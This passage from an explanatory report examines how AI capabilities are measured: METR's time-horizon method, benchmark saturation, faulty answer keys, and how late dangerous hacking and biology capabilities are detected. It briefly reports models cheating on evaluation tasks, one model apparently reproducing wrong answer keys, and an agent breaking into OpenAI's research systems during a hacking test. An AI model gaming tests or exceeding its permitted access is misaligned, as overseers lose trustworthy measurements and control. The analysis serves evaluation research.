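Here α is the AI model's ability. This baseline already predicted unseen results better than METR's published method on 11 of 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian first replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but can't turn downwards. Every AI model shares the same f, so it converts human time to AI difficulty. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each AI model, and these did no better than the baseline.

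Nguyen and Fithian's other method lets tasks of the same length differ:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

This method is called explanatory item response theory because it uses human time and task family to explain part of a task's difficulty and estimates the rest from the pattern of passes and failures. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all passes or all failures. In fact, 83% were, so eight runs at a task provide much less evidence than eight independent observations would.

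To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each method on four and predicted results on the fifth. They scored the predictions using four rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, and both of their methods beat the baseline on all 12 combinations. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models the three curves almost coincide, so the better fit changes the estimated horizons for 2023 and 2024 more than the current ones.

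The conversion curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Suppose 30-minute tasks are only 0.3 units harder than 3-minute tasks, 5-hour tasks are 2 units harder than 30-minute tasks, and the slope is 1.

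| 50% horizon | Passes 3-minute tasks | Passes 30-minute tasks | Passes 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

The first tenfold increase in the horizon adds at most seven points to any of these pass rates, and the next adds between 34 and 38 points to each, even though the two increases look equal to someone tracking only the horizon.

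Reading time may partly explain the flat stretch. If everyone spends five minutes on the instructions, a task with one minute of real work takes six minutes and a task with five minutes of real work takes ten. Human times are then a poor guide to which task is harder. This is only a guess, and it would not easily explain a flat stretch that extends to 30 minutes.

### A graph of ability under another name

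Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, that their item response method produced. α has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted the values to match METR's graph as closely as possible. The adjusted values were almost identical to METR's estimates, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer to them than the time horizons from the same method were.

The match arises because an AI model's ability depends on its results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch of the scale barely affects it. The baseline also uses all the tasks, then converts the result to a time by assuming a straight line. If the true conversion curve bends, METR's graph still shows ability well, but its labels in minutes are slightly wrong. Nguyen and Fithian think the graph would still be valuable in that case, but should not be called a graph of time horizons.

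Outside its flat stretch, the conversion curve roughly fits Lewis's suggestion that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, and the exponential growth in horizons corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability. But the ability scale gets its equal steps from the logistic curve, so Lewis's objection to item response theory applies here too. Nguyen and Fithian have shown that METR's trend does not depend on the exact conversion from time to difficulty, but not that ability has a natural unit.

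### Two tests for any human-time scale

Nguyen and Fithian propose checking two properties before relying on a scale like this. One is predictiveness, or how well human time predicts which tasks AI will find hard. To check it, they plot each task's estimated AI difficulty against its human time and compare the slope of the curve with the scatter around it. They also draw a reference line on which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but poorly for those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

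The other property is comparability, which means that multiplying human time by the same factor adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. To check this, a tester can pick task lengths that are each about four times the last, such as 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. The tester then draws a line for each length showing successive AI models' chance of success. If the lines are evenly spaced, equal multiples are comparable. In METR's data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. A straight-line method can't show this because it forces even spacing.

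Both tests assume that the tasks represent the skill, that a single number captures each task's difficulty, and that human times are comparable across tasks. Most critics of METR's graph have attacked those assumptions, and a good result on both tests would not answer them. A straight line up to 30 hours also does not imply a straight line beyond it. The next stretch could be unusually steep or flat, and testers would have to build and time longer tasks to find out.

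### Outside software

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng estimated horizons from other benchmarks, including science questions, computer use and self-driving. The data for any single benchmark were noisy, but together they suggested similar exponential growth across domains, although the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so we can infer almost nothing about the horizon in laboratory biology, for example, from a two-hour horizon in software.

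A critic of METR's graph argues in Transformer, an AI news outlet, that these benchmarks do not independently confirm it, because many of their human times are annotators' guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The SWE-bench Verified result shows that guessed times can badly distort a trend. Guesses by different annotators seem less likely to produce exponential growth in every domain, but the companies' training could, because it is common to all the benchmarks.

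In some domains, human working time predicts AI success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng found only a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and doubted whether a time horizon was sound there. The low correlation makes sense because a person may need an hour to watch a film but only a second to answer a question about it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This second result is more serious because it covers ordinary work.

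Ord points out that AI still fails at some tasks that take people moments, such as certain spatial reasoning problems, while it quickly does others that would take people an extremely long time. METR's definition already excludes length that comes from repetition. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Waiting can also inflate the length of laboratory tasks, since a culture that grows for a week adds a week to the task without making the experiment any harder to plan.

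### From a trend to a particular danger

For a developer who wants lead time, the doubling time matters more than the absolute horizons, and it is also the part of the method that has held up best. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If every horizon is too high by a factor of two, the date is only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time is twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later. Errors in the human times of the size that ErnestScribbler examined would therefore shift a forecast by months, provided that they affect short and long tasks alike.

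Forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular dangerous task requires more than the trend. It also requires an estimate of how long the task would take a person, and a horizon measured on similar work with a token budget like the one an attacker would use. The task must also be about as hard for AI as others of its length, or the average can mislead. The model with a 50-minute horizon in the table above passes 13% of eight-hour tasks. If most tasks are all-or-nothing for a given model, as the unanimous runs suggest, this model may already solve about one eight-hour task in eight reliably. A developer who expected three more doublings of the horizon before eight-hour attacks became a concern would be too late if the attack was one the model could already carry out.

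Testers can reduce that risk without waiting for a model that completes the attack. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models tend to do better or worse than expected on the same tasks, so older models' results on shorter pieces of similar work can help testers judge whether that kind of task is unusually easy for AI. If human time predicts success on those pieces, the developer has some grounds for extending the trend to the full attack. If it doesn't, as with the video questions, the horizon measures progress in software, and the developer needs a different measure for that danger.

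## What happens when models reach the top of the scale

A scale based on human working time can measure only up to the length of its longest task. Until November 2026, the longest task in METR's suite took a human about 30 hours, and by February 2026 one model was already passing many of the longest tasks.

### Why a logarithmic scale still runs out

Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of five lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours), and each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of passing it. The table shows how precisely this suite measures the horizons of four models. An error factor of 2 means that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true horizon.

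| True 50% horizon | Expected passes out of 50 | 95% error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 25 | 1.9 |
| 16 hours | 38 | 2.0 |
| 64 hours | 46 | 2.8 |
| 256 hours | 49 | 6.4 |

Each horizon is four times the one before, but the last quadrupling adds only three passes. The figure of 6.4 is also too optimistic, because a model with a 256-hour horizon has a 31% chance of passing all 50 tasks, and its estimated horizon would then be infinite. The table also assumes that the tester knows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but METR has to estimate that for each model, which adds to the error.

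If the tester makes every task four times longer, the suite will measure a 64-hour horizon as well as it used to measure a 16-hour one. When horizons double every four months, that extension lasts eight months. Each further eight months requires tasks four times longer again and four times as many hours of human work to time them, so the work grows exponentially even though the steps look equal on a logarithmic axis.

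### METR's suite at the start of 2026

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite, which had 228 tasks instead of 170. The number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

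The new tasks also changed the results for older models. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which widened the gap between them from four doublings to almost six. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is likely because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found a stable doubling time when it varied the human times, so it doesn't rule out a shift caused by changing the tasks.

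METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours, then revised it to about 12 after correcting a mistake in the analysis on 3 March. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so few tasks remained that could show its limits.

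With so few tasks, each one strongly affected the estimate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the expanded suite "now nearly saturated" about a month after its release.

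### One set of results, several horizons

In March, METR published a note on how much its estimates depended on analytical choices. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because that model was closest to the top of the suite's difficulty range. Every figure below comes from the same attempts by Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original method, with a penalty on steep curves | about 14.5 hours |
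| Corrected method, without the penalty | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The penalty, which statisticians call regularisation, was the mistake that METR corrected on 3 March. It made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the model's horizon. A weak model's horizon gets shorter. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

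METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the relationship between task length and success. Among the reasonable ones, estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. When METR tested each method on families of tasks left out of the fit, using the same slope for all models gave the best predictions, but several other methods, including the original one, did almost as well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer an estimate of 8 hours over one of 12 hours.

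About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed four of these 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed them 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. If so, a few tasks that happened to suit one model added almost five hours to its horizon.

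The task lengths are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this inflation, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the 50% horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

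All six figures fall inside the published interval, though the lowest is only just inside it. The highest and lowest are 1.4 doublings apart, which is about six months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

### Fewer failures, shorter horizon

The note also shows that a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model passes more tasks. METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

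The software picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable. If a curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on a trivial task and the model fails it, that failure multiplies the probability of the whole set of results by 0.001. A shallower curve that gives the model a 98% chance multiplies it by 0.02, which is 20 times as large. A few careless failures on short tasks can therefore make the fitted curve shallower. Because the curve has only two parameters, it also becomes shallower among long tasks, and the 50% point moves to the right.

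The reported horizons are enough to roughly reconstruct the two curves, using an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes before the change and 2 hours 10 minutes after it.

| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, short failures changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

METR did not change the results on long tasks, yet the predicted success rate at 30 hours fell by 13 points. If the suite had included many tasks longer than 30 hours, their results would have kept that prediction from shifting. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, which is again consistent with its being near the top of the suite's range.

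Of two models that do equally well on long tasks, the one that fails more easy tasks can get the longer time horizon. One fix METR tried was to assume that every model fails at least one attempt in 200, however short the task, so that failures on easy tasks distort the fit less.

### An early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite, which had only five tasks that long.

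*Over eight months of progress in two* roughly estimates what the suite could have missed. It converts the model's gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, which would take it from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The 87-hour figure is a guess, because the conversion assumes that the two measures kept moving together as they had for earlier models.

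METR's longest tasks could hardly distinguish a model with a 16-hour time horizon from one with an 87-hour horizon. Suppose the five longest tasks take 20 hours each and success rates fall with task length as slowly as they did for Opus 4.6. The first model would pass 2.3 of the five on average and the second would pass 3.5, a difference of about one task, which luck alone often produces.

### The update of November 2026

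Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's range with tasks of up to about 200 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (110 days), which is between METR's earlier version 1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

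Raising the length of the longest task from 30 hours to 200 adds 2.7 doublings, or ten months of progress at that pace. The useful gain may be smaller. METR stopped trusting its old suite at 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. If the new suite becomes unreliable at a similar fraction, its limit is a little above 100 hours, which models would reach from 40 hours in about five months.

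Timing one person on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the human times for the added tasks are estimates. METR reports a separate index, MCI, alongside the horizons. A second index is a useful check to the extent that it doesn't rely on the same tasks and human-time estimates.

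Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. A program can grade a 100-hour software project cheaply only if the specification is precise, and AI agents seem to do especially well on precisely specified work. On MirrorCode, a software benchmark discussed in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, agents handle longer tasks than they do in METR's suite. METR has suggested that this is because MirrorCode has precise specifications that agents can check their work against, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. The same model would have a longer time horizon on a suite extended with such tasks than on one extended with vaguer projects of the same length. *Exploring the capabilities spike* found it hard to explain the difference with simple, measurable properties of tasks, so testers can't easily correct for it.

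Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

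These tasks are far from their ceiling, but the evaluation-design task appears to be at its floor. By late 2026, METR was running out of program-checked tasks hard enough to measure further progress, and it could detect little progress on tasks that need an expert to check.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out the formula they used to measure saturation. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of questions,

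R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in units of random error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The formula makes it fairly easy for a benchmark to count as saturated, because it divides the variance by √n, while an ordinary standard error divides it by n. On a benchmark of 500 questions with scores of 92% and 88%, the index is 0.82. The usual formula would put the same gap at about two standard errors, which many statisticians would consider a real difference. Dividing by √n makes sense if many questions resemble each other, since 500 similar questions provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Still, the "nearly half" figure depends partly on this choice.

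The index also measures only how closely scores bunch together. If the best and fifth-best models scored 3% and 1% on the same 500 questions, the index would again be about 0.8, although the models would be near the floor. An analyst has to look at the scores to know which end of the scale the models have reached.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for newer benchmarks is more worrying for anyone who plans to replace an old test with a new one.

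Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate, while keeping the test data private made no clear difference. Keeping the data private prevents models from seeing the answers in advance, but models that have learned to solve the problems can still reach the top of the scale.

### Ceilings made of wrong answers

Lee points out that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

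Item response theory offers a way to find the faulty questions. It adds a fourth parameter to the usual curve:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance of matching the answer key by guessing, as before, and d is the chance that an extremely capable model matches it. For a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, more capable models match it less often than weaker ones.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this to 114 models and nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. It fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong answer keys. The main judge of this was another AI model, GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, so the figure partly measures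 agreement among models.

Many of the errors came from older datasets. Mistakes in GSM8K, for example, reappeared in later benchmarks that reused its questions. If a tester replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one built from the same material, the new benchmark may therefore have the same false ceiling.

A score above the false ceiling is suspicious, because a model can get there only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Training on the test questions or tuning the model too closely to the benchmark could explain this.

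The method works least well on tasks at the edge of models' abilities, where a safety tester would most want to use it. The main fit leaves out questions on which all the models gave the same answer. Land and Bikel regard unanimous disagreement with the answer key as a sign of an error, but on such tasks it could just as well mean that the question is too hard.

Tests of agents have faulty tasks too. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. A broken long task that nobody can pass can shorten a model's measured time horizon, but failures on broken short tasks look like careless slips, and near the top of the scale a few of these can lengthen the horizon by hours.

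### Losing the upper bound

METR's intervals show how quickly a test can stop providing evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete software tasks lasting a 40-hour week. On version 1.1, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, so the developer could say with some confidence that the model fell short. Less than three months later, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate had little more than doubled and was still far below 40 hours, but the upper limit had risen more than fivefold. METR still had evidence that the new model was very capable, but it could no longer set a useful upper limit on the model's ability, so the developer could not rule out that the model had reached 40 hours.

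Anthropic had used automated evaluations to argue that its earlier models could not replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, which was one of its capability thresholds. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those evaluations, so its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) relied instead on a survey of 16 Anthropic researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

Constantin reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's co-founder David Slater said that by late 2025 the company regarded those tests as "totally saturated". As of July 2026, US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the hacking skills of frontier models. Classified tests may be harder because they could include real targets and methods that nobody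 would publish, but if Akhtar and colleagues are right, secrecy alone won't stop models from saturating them.

### What replaces a saturated test, and at what cost

Harder tasks are the most direct replacement for a saturated benchmark. METR pays at least $50 an hour for human attempts, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000, and more if many attempts failed, as they often did on METR's longer tasks. Recruitment may be a bigger problem than cost, since an experienced programmer might have to leave a job to spend four weeks on a test. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted in March that it could create enough long tasks of the same kind to keep up with models through the end of the year.

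An evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR, although the 1,000 or so runs should take about a day. The rest of the time goes to fixing broken infrastructure, choosing the right tools for the model, and checking by hand for runs in which the model cheated. Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to cheat and give reviewers more to read.

Surveys of experts are much cheaper and faster, and they can cover work that no benchmark includes. Anthropic's researchers knew the model and the job it would have to do. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it and shared much of the same experience, so their 16 answers provide less evidence than 16 independent assessments would. Nobody has measured how often a survey like this is wrong, whereas a benchmark with a known error rate can be compared with the next one.

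Trials with people measure a model's real effect more closely, but they can fail as the model gets better. METR had been running a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. According to the *Progress Report*, some developers declined to join the follow-up study, or kept some work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The study therefore lost the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than the data showed. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

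A newer design avoids some of these problems by giving AI to every participant. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned people Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The score is continuous, so it can separate two models that would both pass an ordinary test, but it still has a ceiling because a script can be made only so fast. The pilot also covers a single task and compares two models with each other, so it can show that Fable 5 is more useful, but not what Fable 5 is unable to do.

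Outside assessors can also examine evidence from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to information on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This evidence has no maximum score, and it concerns the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. Because the main evidence is secret, outsiders can't check the assessment the way they can check METR's time-horizon analysis, which they can rerun on public data to argue about whether 12 hours should be 8.

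## Have these measures given warning in time?

To judge whether a warning came in time, an analyst needs to know when a measure first clearly indicated a capability and when the capability arrived. Evaluators have rarely recorded both dates. The record is most complete for hacking and has more gaps for AI research. In biology, it consists mainly of high test scores and one laboratory trial that found no clear effect.

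### How gaps in testing delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simple mathematical model of late detection. It has five quantities:

- y is a level of danger, on a single scale from 0 to 10.
- y_t is the true level of the newest AI system, which evaluators can't see.
- ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected.
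- y* is the capability threshold.
- r(y) is the test sensitivity, or how readily the tests pick up danger at level y.

Tests for dangers above the system's true level always fail, and there are no false alarms, so ŷ can only be too low. When the true level has passed the threshold and reached y_t, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

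With a constant sensitivity k, this becomes e^(−k(y_t − y*)). Only tests between the threshold and the system's current level can reveal the crossing.

In the worked cases below, the threshold is level 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. Dense testing means k = 2, sparse testing means k = 0.5, and "almost none" means k = 0.1.

| Tests | Average delay, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
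|---|---|---|
| Dense everywhere | 0.5 steps | almost zero |
| Sparse everywhere | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| Dense up to level 6, almost none above | just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| Sparse up to level 6, almost none above | 1.3 steps | 41% |
| Almost none up to level 6, dense above | about 1.4 steps | almost zero |

The third and fourth cases resemble a ceiling effect, because the tests cover little beyond the threshold. A system that gets past them undetected will probably stay undetected. The last case resembles a floor effect, because the tests are too hard for a system that has only just crossed the threshold. Evaluators therefore detect the crossing about one step late.

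Bova and colleagues measure the delay in units of progress. If danger rises twice as fast, a delay of 1.5 steps lasts half as many months, but the system is just as far past the threshold when someone notices. Running the suite only every six months adds another three months to the delay on average, and up to six.

These tests can't detect a crossing before it happens, so evaluators can get advance warning only by setting an alarm below the threshold. If the alarm is set at level 3, sparse testing has a 63% chance of triggering it before the system reaches level 5, and dense testing has a 98% chance. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

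The numbers are only illustrative, and real dangers vary along more than one dimension. Assuming that tests never give false alarms is also generous, as the biology evidence suggests.

### Hacking

The table puts the cyber results from earlier sections in order of date and adds one real incident.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pass rate on Cybench | No success on tasks that took the fastest human team over 11 minutes |
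| Late 2025 | Public cyber benchmarks | The security company Armadin considers them "totally saturated" |
| February 2026 | Steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, released this month, averages 16 of 32 and never finishes |
| April 2026 | Steps on The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finishes three of ten runs |
| May 2026 | AISI time horizons, 2.5 million tokens | Without the token limit, recent models succeed too often to calculate a horizon |
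| June 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in April |
| July 2026 | AISI time horizons, 50 million tokens | About 14 hours for the best models |
| 19 July 2026 | Real infrastructure | An agent breaks into OpenAI's research systems during a hacking evaluation |

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, links to OpenAI's account of the July breach, which happened during tests on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It is a useful date because the target was real. It isn't the date on which AI first became useful to hackers, since attackers were already using models in 2025 with people guiding them. An analyst who counts guided attacks would put the arrival of strong real-world ability earlier than one who counts only independent ones.

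If the event to predict is the completed attack in April, saturation came perhaps four to six months earlier, but it was a vague warning.

Step counts gave a more specific warning, about two months ahead going by the models' release dates. The public may have had less time, because AISI reported the Opus 4.6 score in its April account of the Mythos result. A forecaster would also have needed to know that Opus 4.6 was close to finishing. The step count alone may not have shown this, since another model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

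It is harder to judge whether time horizons gave warning in time, because the forecast depends so much on the token budget. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI's cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and the best models reached about 2 hours at 80% success. The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, was 3.3 doublings away, or nearly 16 months. At 50 million tokens, the best horizon was 14 hours and the trend was about 60% steeper, which put a 20-hour task only about six weeks away. The choice of budget alone therefore moves the forecast by more than a year. By then, Mythos Preview had already completed the attack in three runs out of ten with a budget of 100 million tokens, though the comparison is rough because that is an easier standard than 80% success.

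Epoch AI's cyber index appeared in June, too late to warn of the April result.

The cyber record can therefore show the order of events, but not reliably how far ahead each measure gave warning. A stronger check would be backtesting, which means forecasting later results from earlier ones alone and comparing the forecasts with the actual results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of forecasting agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted scores directly from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of capability. Forecasts of real attacks would be harder to backtest, because there are few attacks and victims don't report them all.

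### Biology

Models did well early on in tests of laboratory knowledge. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, researchers released a biology benchmark called Lab-Bench in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions. Human experts with internet access scored roughly 79%.

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models, an argument they can no longer make now that scores are this high.

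*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) later tested the practical effect by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. It found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed a core set of tasks. The near-expert score on laboratory instructions came at least nine months before the release of the models used in this trial.

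A knowledge test can warn too early because knowledge is only one of the things an experiment requires. Suppose a novice has to understand a protocol, carry out the steps by hand and work out what went wrong. Without AI, the chances of managing each are 50%, 20% and 20%, so 2% of novices succeed overall. If a model raises the first chance to 95% and doesn't change the other two, still only 3.8% succeed. The knowledge score would be nearly perfect, but about 96% of novices would fail.

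The trial may also have had a floor effect. Suppose 5% of unaided novices complete the core tasks and AI doubles that to 10%. With 153 people split about evenly into two groups, a standard test would find the difference significant only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a doubling. Partial credit for completed steps would help for the same reason it helps with AI agents.

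Trials with people are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The results are good evidence that the 2024 knowledge scores did not mean immediate danger, but weak evidence about the models companies were releasing by then.

Whether the knowledge tests gave a false alarm or a long lead time depends on whether AI goes on to make novices much more capable in the laboratory. If it does, developers who prepared early will have used the time well. In the meantime, safeguards adopted in response to an early warning can block legitimate biology, and people may take the next warning less seriously. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing, saying that developers dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal, especially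 when a deadline is close.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version of the company's policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

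Outside reviewers had already questioned how Anthropic judged this danger. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own evaluations. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

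In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

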